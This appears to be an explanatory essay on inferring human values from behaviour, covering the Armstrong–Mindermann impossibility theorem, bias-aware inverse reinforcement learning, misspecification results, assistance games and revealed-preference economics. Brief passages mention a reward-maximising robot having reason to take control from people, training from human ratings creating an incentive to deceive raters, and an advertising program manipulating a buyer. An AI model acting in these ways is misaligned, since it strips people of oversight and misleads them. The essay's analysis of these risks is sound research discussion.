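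The theorem holds because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. If R is the reward function with the widest range between its best and worst policies, the machine's regret under R is the distance from the value of its policy to the top of that range. Its regret under −R is the distance from the same value to the bottom, because reversing the signs turns the worst policy into the best. The two regrets add up to the whole range, so at least one must be half the range or more.

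Suppose a robot has to send a visitor up by the stairs or the lift, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it always picks the stairs, its regret is 2 when the visitor's reward is −1 for the stairs and 1 for the lift. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1. No policy can guarantee a lower average, so without assumptions about the visitor's rationality, the robot's observations can't help it improve on the coin toss in the worst case.

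### Five explanations of one commute

Suppose the woman takes the stairs when she is on time and the lift when she is late, although the lift is so busy at nine o'clock that the stairs would be quicker. Most people would say that she likes the exercise, wants to be punctual and is wrong about the lift. The stairs might be worth 1 in both cases, and the lift 0 when she is on time and −1 when she is late. Her planner then picks the higher-valued route when she is on time and the lower-valued one when she is late.

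Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that produce any given behaviour without saying anything sensible about the person. They also show that reversing the signs in a sensible pair gives another one that fits. Applied to the woman, this makes five explanations:

| Explanation | Rewards when on time (stairs, lift) | Rewards when late (stairs, lift) | How she chooses | Best advice when on time; when late |
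|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | Higher number when on time, lower when late | Stairs; stairs |
| Sensible, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | Lower number when on time, higher when late | Lift; lift |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Same behaviour whatever the numbers | None |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the higher number | Stairs; lift |
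| Anti-greedy planner, the negative of that reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the lower number | Lift; stairs |

With the indifferent planner, the woman acts without wanting anything. With the greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, she wants to do exactly what she does, including turning up late. With the anti-greedy planner, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every morning. Under the reversed version of the sensible explanation, she dislikes exercise, wants to be late, and makes mistakes only when she is on time.

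All five explanations predict the same behaviour on every future morning. But a helper that maximised the rewards from one of them could give her any of the four possible combinations of advice.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Absurd explanations fit the data in every science, and scientists usually exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation that works. This principle is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. They argue that the razor does not exclude the degenerate pairs, for the following reasons:

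1. Any program that describes a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few instructions more than the policy. For the indifferent planner, the program describes the policy and adds a zero. For the greedy planner, it adds a rule that gives 1 point to any action that matches the policy and an instruction to pick the action with the most points. So all three degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair possible.
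3. Reversing a sensible pair takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. So the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

They also argue, less formally, that the sensible pair is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of each mistake the person makes. In the example, the woman loses 2 points every time she is late and nothing when she is on time. With the greedy planner she never makes a mistake, and with the anti-greedy planner she always loses exactly 1 point, so neither of those pairs has to list the size of each mistake.

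Describing real biases would take a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state how strong this effect is for each of them, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging as well as the person being judged.

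Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent planner is still among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we can easily build others that meet this requirement, for example with a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

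### How strong is the argument?

The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour is beyond dispute, but the results about simplicity are less secure, partly because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character prints the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short to write. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an old and unsolved problem.

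Reviewers for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, raised further doubts about an earlier version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). According to the published reviews, one reviewer thought the paper had little factual support because it included no experiment with people. Another objected that the paper did not justify a key assumption, that the sensible pair contains a lot of information beyond the policy. This reviewer found the authors' reply on that point convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the regret theorem added little to the one Everitt and colleagues had proved. The later version presents the greater complexity of the sensible pair as a conjecture.

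There is good reason to doubt the conjecture, because the sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest one available. The woman's values and biases presumably produce her behaviour, so the shortest program that reproduces everything she does might use them. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and add a little to it, which would make the sensible pair slightly simpler.

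*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a shorter argument for the conjecture, which is that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. That seems right, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. The same is true of any program that generates the woman's behaviour, since many different programs could have generated it, and yet one of them must be the shortest.

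Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, Occam's razor would be a weak safeguard. The sensible pair would be only two minus signs shorter than its reversal, and in a language where picking the lowest number is the basic operation, the reversal might be shorter. It would be rash to let a powerful machine choose on that basis between what a person wants and the exact opposite.

The razor may fail in physics too, but the failure matters less there. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as one with no starting conditions and a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it did. Physicists who only want predictions can use any version that predicts correctly, but a machine that is supposed to help the woman needs the right split, because it will maximise R and try to avoid the errors in p. The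 comparison has some force when physicists want to say what would have happened under different conditions, since they then need the right split too. But they can often check their answers by setting up those conditions and looking, whereas no similar experiment shows which of the woman's acts were mistakes.

### How people manage it

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people constantly judge each other's aims and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People can't have learned these just by observing behaviour. For example, somebody who sees the woman waiting for the lift at nine o'clock assumes without thinking that she wants to be on time.

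If that is right, a reading of someone's values is correct by a human standard. *Dehumanisation errors* accepts this and holds that people interpret one another in much the same way, and that their interpretations tend to agree with how the person being interpreted sees things. An error is a departure from this common way of interpreting people. Because people don't agree perfectly, the standard will always be somewhat uncertain.

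*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is more optimistic about machines, although it accepts that inferring rewards from behaviour is impossible in full generality. It points out that most people learn what others intend, and that machines have learned other fuzzy concepts from enough labelled examples. A machine might learn what counts as a motive in the same way, without splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function. This is compatible with the theorem because the labels would come from people. A person who labels the woman's wait for the lift as a mistake is applying the shared assumptions, and the machine learns them from the labels.

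It is not clear how much a machine needs to assume. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understands human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes a more precise assumption. Its learner watches several imperfect demonstrators and has an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible performance. Under certain conditions, a finite number of demonstrators is enough to rule out every reward function that would make an ideal expert's behaviour clearly suboptimal. But the limits have to come from a source other than the demonstrators' behaviour.

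The choice of assumptions matters even more when the machine can influence the person. Suppose an advertising program shows the woman a manipulative advert for supplements, and she buys them. She may now value the supplements and have chosen rationally, or her values may be unchanged and the advert may have overridden them. Her behaviour fits both explanations, but a program built on the first would count every successful manipulation as a satisfied desire.

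The latter assumption has its own danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot whose only goal is to satisfy R has a reason to take control away from people, because everyone pursues R imperfectly. Their framework doesn't represent a person's wish to run her own life unless somebody includes it in R.

### Would speech or brain scans help?

The theorem also covers what people say, because speaking is behaviour. The woman could say that she wants to be on time and takes the lift because she thinks it is quicker. But if she were anti-greedy in everything, she would say this because she wanted to say the opposite. To learn from her words, a machine still has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind fairly well. That assumption is much easier to believe than that all her choices are optimal, so speech helps a great deal in practice.

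The same is true of the ratings that companies use to train language models. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that any method for estimating people's reward function from their stated preferences has to assume a model of how they form those preferences, and that a poor model is likely to give a poor estimate. In studies with human participants, they tested whether they could get people to express preferences that fit the model better.

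Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to consider whether brain data, which concerns what happens before a person acts, is more promising. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this situation.

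Alice's call fits both wanting to win and wanting to lose, but the calculations behind it differ. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her reasoning directly could apparently tell which calculation she was making.

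However, this works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable in a printed program might be named "chance of winning", but Alice's neurons have no names. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation, white-box knowledge adds its internal workings, and structured white-box knowledge adds what each part means, such as which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, even an agent's complete algorithm is not enough to determine its reward function or how rational it is.

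Brain data would still rule out many explanations. If a scan showed that Alice's decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's face, the flattery explanation would need substantial revision. But to label a pattern of brain activity "wanting to win", researchers have to find out when it occurs, probably by watching what people do and asking them what they want.

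## What happens when the people observed make mistakes?

Programs that infer rewards avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming a planner, and most assume that people are optimal or noisily rational. But people repeat some mistakes, and a program that makes either assumption will interpret those mistakes as preferences.

Suppose a man decides every afternoon whether to eat a slice of cake at a café. The cake gives him pleasure worth 4 straight away, but later causes indigestion and poor sleep, a harm worth −6. Going without is worth 0. When he decides, he counts later harm at half its size, so the cake seems to be worth 4 − 3 = 1 and he eats it. By his own values, with the harm counted in full, it is worth 4 − 6 = −2. This habit of giving too little weight to later consequences is called *present bias*.

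Three hypothetical programs are given the correct value for the pleasure he gets from cake and must infer the later harm. The first assumes that he is rational. Because he eats the cake, it concludes that the later harm is at most 4, so cake is on balance good for him or at least neutral.

The second program assumes that he is noisily rational, with β set to 1, so it can treat a single slice as a slip. A noisily rational man who lost 2 by eating cake would still eat it on about 12 afternoons in 100. But if the man's choices vary in the same way around his biased estimate of 1, he eats it on about 73 in 100. The program calculates ln(73/27), which is about 1, and infers that the cake is worth 1 to him and the later cost is 3, becoming more confident in these values the longer it watches him.

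The third program correctly models him as halving later costs. It solves 4 − c/2 = 1 and gets the right answer, c = 6.

Even the third program must be told the pleasure p. Otherwise it can infer from the afternoons only that p − c/2 = 1. A pleasure of 1 with no later harm would fit, and so would a pleasure of 10 with a later harm of 18. Seeing him order in advance would help. On Monday, Friday's cake and its after-effects both lie in the future, so he halves both and values the order at 2 − 3 = −1. He therefore orders cake only about 27 times in 100. That rate gives a second equation, (p − c)/2 = −1, and solving the two gives p = 4 and c = 6.

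A program can infer that eating the cake leaves him worse off even without data on the strength of his bias. If b is the weight he gives to later outcomes, his Monday choices imply that b(p − c) = −1. The cake is then worth −1/b, which is negative for any positive b. But this assumes that his Monday judgement is sound. He may forget on Mondays how good the cake is, in which case his afternoon choices are better evidence of what he wants.

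### Inferring the bias along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers preferences, beliefs and present bias together. Its simulated people may discount hyperbolically, which means they divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, such a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because they value the $110 at only 110/2, or $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days (valued at $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (valued at $3.23), but switches to the $100 when day 30 comes.

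People with this bias may or may not foresee its effects. In a small simulated town, a *naive* agent who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A *sophisticated* agent with similar preferences expects to give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program computes how probable the observed walk would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, foresight and noise, and gives more weight to the combinations that make the walk more probable. From the naive agent's walk, it infers either that the agent's choices are very noisy or that the agent values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, the program also allows for the possibility that the sophisticated agent was heading there without knowing it was closed.

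In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not model present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them chose the café. That is close to an even split, 27 people against 23, although Evans and colleagues present it as agreement with the program.

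A larger experiment, in which 120 people rated explanations of the two walks, gives better support. They gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it, but they had already seen the agent choose the café twice. People who had not seen those choices wrote more often that the agent had a false belief or simply liked the place. Because the agents were imaginary, agreement with human judges can only show that the program makes the same assumptions as people. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

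### Missing information and short records

Present bias is especially misleading when observation ends too soon. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a program that assumed rationality plus noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it on day nine, the program treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate went back roughly to where it had started. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

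Most available records are short or have gaps. Internet companies hold brief snapshots of many people, and it is hard to tell from these whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Companies that follow individuals for years mainly see what those people do online. They might record a student reading course notes every evening but miss the exam and the job the notes were for.

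A program can also misread people's preferences by assuming they know something they don't. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Modelling beliefs as well as preferences can prevent this error, as Evans and colleagues did for the noodle shop, but some failures of knowledge are hard to model. For example, people forget some passwords and not others, and a program that observes someone resetting a password every week may infer that they want to reset it.

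Longer observation would fix some but not all of these errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a very wide range of situations. People still doubt it because of what they know about addiction, and that knowledge is hard to write into a program as a formal assumption.

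### Can a program learn the bias from data?

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one option is to have the program learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training the network on a person's behaviour teaches it to imitate how that person plans. The researchers can then infer the person's reward function by adjusting the one given to the network until its output matches what the person did.

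The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar mazes, but the impossibility theorem still applies under that assumption, so they had to add another. In one method, they used 7,000 examples with known rewards to train a network to plan as the person does, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. In the other, they had no known rewards and assumed that people are close to rational, so they first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

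The demonstrators were twelve kinds of simulated agent, including naive and sophisticated discounters, agents that saw only nearby rewards, and overconfident ones. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average over twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
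| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% |

So learning the bias helped only when the method started from an assumption. The method in the last row could fit the behaviour with almost any reward function.

That method was also the best at predicting behaviour. With optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of their moves after the researchers had rearranged the walls, but its inferred rewards were the worst of any method and nearly worthless. Another method, which used an exact planning calculation instead of the neural network, predicted only 25.7% of the moves, yet its inferred rewards were good enough to collect 98.1% of the maximum reward. Several moves in a maze are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction accuracy.

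Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's inaccuracy hurts performance far more than learning the bias helps. This held for optimal demonstrators, where exact planning beat the learned planners by about ten points. Exact planning also scored 96% or more on discounters without noise, perhaps because they usually reached the best square eventually. But it scored only 8.7% on a noisily rational demonstrator, and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. The comparison therefore favours exact planning only if the program starts with a good estimate of how noisy people are.

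### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

The cake example suggests that a biased person can reveal more about his values than a perfectly rational one. When a rational man turns down cake, we learn that its later cost exceeds its pleasure, but not by how much. Another man gives later costs half their weight. On Monday he orders no cake for Friday, but when Friday comes he eats it. The cost must be greater than the pleasure, since he declined on Monday, but less than twice the pleasure, since he gave in on Friday. A program can draw this conclusion only if it has the right model of his bias.

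Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to test how irrationality affects reward inference. They altered the equation that defines rational planning in eight ways, to represent biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. They then simulated each kind of person in 20 small random environments. The inference program was given the type and strength of the irrationality and had to identify which of 64 reward functions the person had. After 30 steps of behaviour, the reward functions of seven of the eight kinds were easier to infer than a rational person's, at least when the irrationality was at its most informative strength. Extreme irrationality often made inference worse.

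They also simulated a driver joining a lane of traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the program learned almost nothing from them. It typically assigned the correct set a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. For these drivers, the program typically assigned the correct set a probability of 50%.

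Noise can help for the same reason. It is the colleague's occasional lift rides that reveal roughly how strongly he prefers the stairs.

All of this depends on how the program models people's mistakes. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, when the program assumed noisy rationality but the people had other biases, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to notice, and the program inferred that the two were worth about the same. It was often enough for the program to assume the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength.

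### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Every model of people will therefore contain errors, so it matters which errors are harmless.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. A program that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes noisy rationality tolerates some. The table shows when the reward it infers is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true reward, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order.

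| What the program gets wrong | Same best policies? | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, if the best action is still the commonest | Yes | Not in general |
| A bias that makes a worse action the commonest | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| What the actions lead to | No | No |

The cake belongs in the third row, since the man eats it on 73 afternoons out of 100 although going without is better for him. Changing β can't correct this, because any positive β still implies that he gains from eating. At most, a low β makes the program treat his choices as weak evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a 2026 paper on training language models from human ratings, argues for setting β separately for each response, because lowering it for every question that tends to provoke a bias also discounts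 the responses that avoided the bias.

The result about discount factors is more surprising, because the error can be tiny. In the earlier stairs example, the woman's discount factor was 0.9, and finishing the climb was worth 2 points. Suppose a program assumes 0.89. Potential shaping lets it add −890 for getting into the lift and +1,000 for getting out, since −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. Her behaviour gives no evidence against this reward function. But if a robot plans for her with the correct factor of 0.9, the lift is worth −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, while the stairs are worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

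Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They proved that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which point the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. The same holds for errors about the effects of actions. For noisily rational models, small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, and such errors are unavoidable when a program estimates behaviour from a limited record.

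These theorems concern the worst case. A program that favoured rewards close to zero would never choose −890 and +1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not ruled out. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too proved that a small error can ruin the inference, but their proof needs a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the recorded moments. They then assumed, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. Under the formal version of this condition,

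expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In experiments with simple mazes and a moon-landing game, some with human players, small modelling errors did not lead to large errors in the reward.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function. That excludes the lift example, in which two functions fit equally well. Their guarantee also wouldn't help much with the cake, because the error there is large. The program predicts that a man with his values would eat 12 slices, and he eats 73.

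Some mistakes disappear with practice. A man who is new to films may watch westerns and comedies for months before he finds out that he prefers thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what a program can learn from someone like him. If the program can assume only that his average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can find his best option by copying his latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to find how much he prefers that option. If he is noisily rational and his estimates of how much he likes each option approach the truth, the program can also learn how strong his preferences are from how often he chooses each option.

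### Letting the machine take part

All the programs described so far only watch. A machine that could also act might ask the cake-eater on Monday what he wants for Friday, and so get evidence that watching him in the afternoons doesn't provide. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the robot a reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game between a human and a robot. In each state both choose an action, and these actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and a set of numbers θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, learning more about θ is useful whenever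 the information could improve later actions. Games of this type are also called assistance games.

The human also has a reason to behave differently, because actions that inform the robot can pay off later. For example, a woman may want a red block on her table, a red and a blue one, or a red and a green one, and not care about the order in which she places them. She puts down the red block first. A robot that assumes she is simply doing the job reasons that she would always start with red if she wanted red alone, and would do so half the time in each of the other cases. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, the robot now gives red alone a probability of one half.

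If she is teaching, she will start with blue or green whenever she wants one of them, because doing so removes the robot's doubt and loses her nothing. A robot that expects this can conclude, if she starts with red, that she wants only red. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of behaviour in their solutions to larger games. The human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she did better as a result. Their method also reduced computation by an exponential factor.

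Computation is still the main practical obstacle, since an exact solution generally requires planning over everything the robot might come to believe. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identified a class of games in which teaching reveals the goal in a single step, after which the rest of the game is easy to solve exactly. They proved that in this class the usual methods of inference can't improve past a certain point, like the robot that could get no further than one half, and that teaching removes this limit. Their demonstration used a simple block-building task.

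*AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles a larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing beforehand what the structure is. It uses this task to develop reinforcement-learning methods that can solve assistance games at scale. It also argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive human raters that ordinary training from human feedback creates, because the assistant's score depends on what the person really wants rather than on ratings.

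Even with that advantage, the assistant still has to model the person. *AssistanceZero* notes that solving these games requires a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant, and that earlier models could differ a lot from real human behaviour. An assistant that assumed the cake-eater was noisily rational would have no reason to deceive him, but it would still bring him more cake. Malik and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but a robot still needs some model of how the human's choices depend on θ.

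A robot that expects to be taught can also mistake ordinary behaviour for a lesson. If the woman is just building and picks up the red block first because it is nearest, the robot will be certain she wants only red, and it will be wrong half the time. People may also teach badly, or act differently because they know they are training a machine.

The game assumes that the human's preferences, θ, are fixed and that the human knows them from the start. But a man who hasn't yet discovered that he likes thrillers can't teach a robot that he does. If the robot keeps recommending comedies in the meantime, it may influence what he comes to like.

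## Do people's choices reveal what they value?

Economists inferred people's preferences from their choices long before computer programs did. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based only on prices and purchases, without reference to pleasure or any other state of mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she *reveals* that she prefers the first. The theory also requires her to be consistent, so she must not buy the second basket on another day when she could have afforded the first.

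Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and a shopper spends £6 on four apples and two pears when she could have bought two apples and four pears for the same price. The next week pears cost £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four pears. Her first basket would now cost only £8, so she has contradicted herself. Later economists proved that a shopper who meets a somewhat stronger condition than avoiding such contradictions behaves as if she were maximising a *utility function*, which gives each basket a number that is higher the more she prefers it. The reward functions that IRL infers rank sequences of actions in a similar way.

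### What else affects a choice

People choose according to what they believe as well as what they want. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the same problem in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), using, for example, Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo's choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. An observer could try to work out Romeo's beliefs from his behaviour too, but only by assuming something about what he wants.

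People also act on principle. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the word *commitment* for doing what one thinks right even when it lowers one's own welfare. A woman who refuses to buy a cheap shirt because forced labourers made it may like the shirt and be worse off without it. Hausman defines a preference as an overall ranking that includes everything the person thinks relevant, including principles, so he would say she prefers not to buy it. But he agrees with Sen that her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her.

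Sen's later work added that a choice can depend on the menu. A polite dinner guest who likes apples takes one when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one, because he doesn't want to take the last apple. His choices alone look inconsistent, since an extra apple should not change the mind of someone who prefers nothing to an apple. An economist can make them consistent by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. This is sensible, but it requires knowing about manners, which can't be learned from the list of choices. And if the economist may redescribe options freely, no set of choices could count as inconsistent.

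### Is prediction enough?

Many economists reply that they don't need to know why people choose, as long as their models predict what people will choose. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that psychological evidence can't refute economic models, because the models contain no claims about psychology.

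This is a good reply for many purposes. A government that wants to know how a sugar tax would affect cake sales can learn a lot from past prices and sales without asking whether customers regret eating the cake. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, grants that treating preferences as black boxes has been very useful in economics for this reason.

The reply is much weaker when the aim is to act on someone's behalf. Suppose half the people who buy anchovies at a shop, including Ben, have mistaken them for tuna. The shop can still forecast its sales, but a program that learned only from Ben's purchases and shopped for him would keep sending him anchovies. Even the shop's forecast would fail if the manufacturer printed a clearer label, so it also helps to know what people believe when predicting their choices in new conditions.

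Welfare economists have run into the same difficulty, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists some of their fixes. Some economists distinguish the preferences people act on from the ones that ought to count, some set aside choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others "launder" preferences to remove biases. The paper argues that every fix relies on a standard from outside the preferences. An addict and an enthusiast may make similar choices, and somebody has to decide that only the addict's are a poor guide to what the person values. A program that tries to learn people's biases from data also needs such a standard.

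### Values as feelings about concepts

Sotala argues that a utility function cannot represent inner conflict because it treats each preference as a unit with no internal structure. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two, although they understand the rule. Taken at face value, their choices suggest that they prefer fewer treats.

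A utility function also doesn't help when the world changes. Under American law, landowners once controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Owners lost very little of what they had cared about, and everybody gained the possibility of air travel. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited to limited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the change was acceptable.

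Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward, so thinking about them feels good or bad. These feelings vary with circumstances. Rats usually dislike a very salty taste, but they want and like it when deprived of salt. Feelings also spread between concepts. A person who is afraid of snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where someone might suggest going. Reinforcement-learning programs do something similar when they pass the value of a state back to the states that lead to it.

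On this account, a machine would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would also have to apply the map to its own conduct. For example, if the person would hate the idea of a machine rewriting their mind to make them easier to please, the machine would not be allowed to do it.

This account explains more than a utility function does, but it seems to count too many things as values. A fear of lifts is a concept with a bad feeling attached, so it would count as a value, although it is too narrow to be one. Sotala tries to exclude compulsions by counting what people like and not what they merely want, and calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it doesn't exclude fears. Sotala also concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why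 people act against their own higher-order desires, which was one of the complaints against utility functions.

### Values inferred from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different gap in the behavioural record: people care about many things they never get a chance to show they care about. Hardly anyone has shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Yet we can be confident that a stranger on another continent doesn't want one, because it would threaten their health, which we have good reason to think they care about. Music services can fill such gaps with statistics about other listeners, but this doesn't work for an event that has never happened to anyone.

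The proposal is that most values are instrumental, meaning that people hold them for the sake of more basic ones. If o is an outcome and the x's are further outcomes that it affects, then

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every x

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of whether x happens if o occurs, minus that expected value if o doesn't occur. Both expected values use the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

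De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination's impact is (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, that is its entire value to her, and it would fall to zero if she learned she was already immune. An IRL program might instead infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then keep booking appointments for her after she became immune, and would have no basis for predicting that she would like better ventilation in her office.

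A utility function could assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't record that Miriam wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu. David Hume made a similar point about exercise in the eighteenth century. In his example, a man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. The woman who climbs to the fourth floor might give the same answers.

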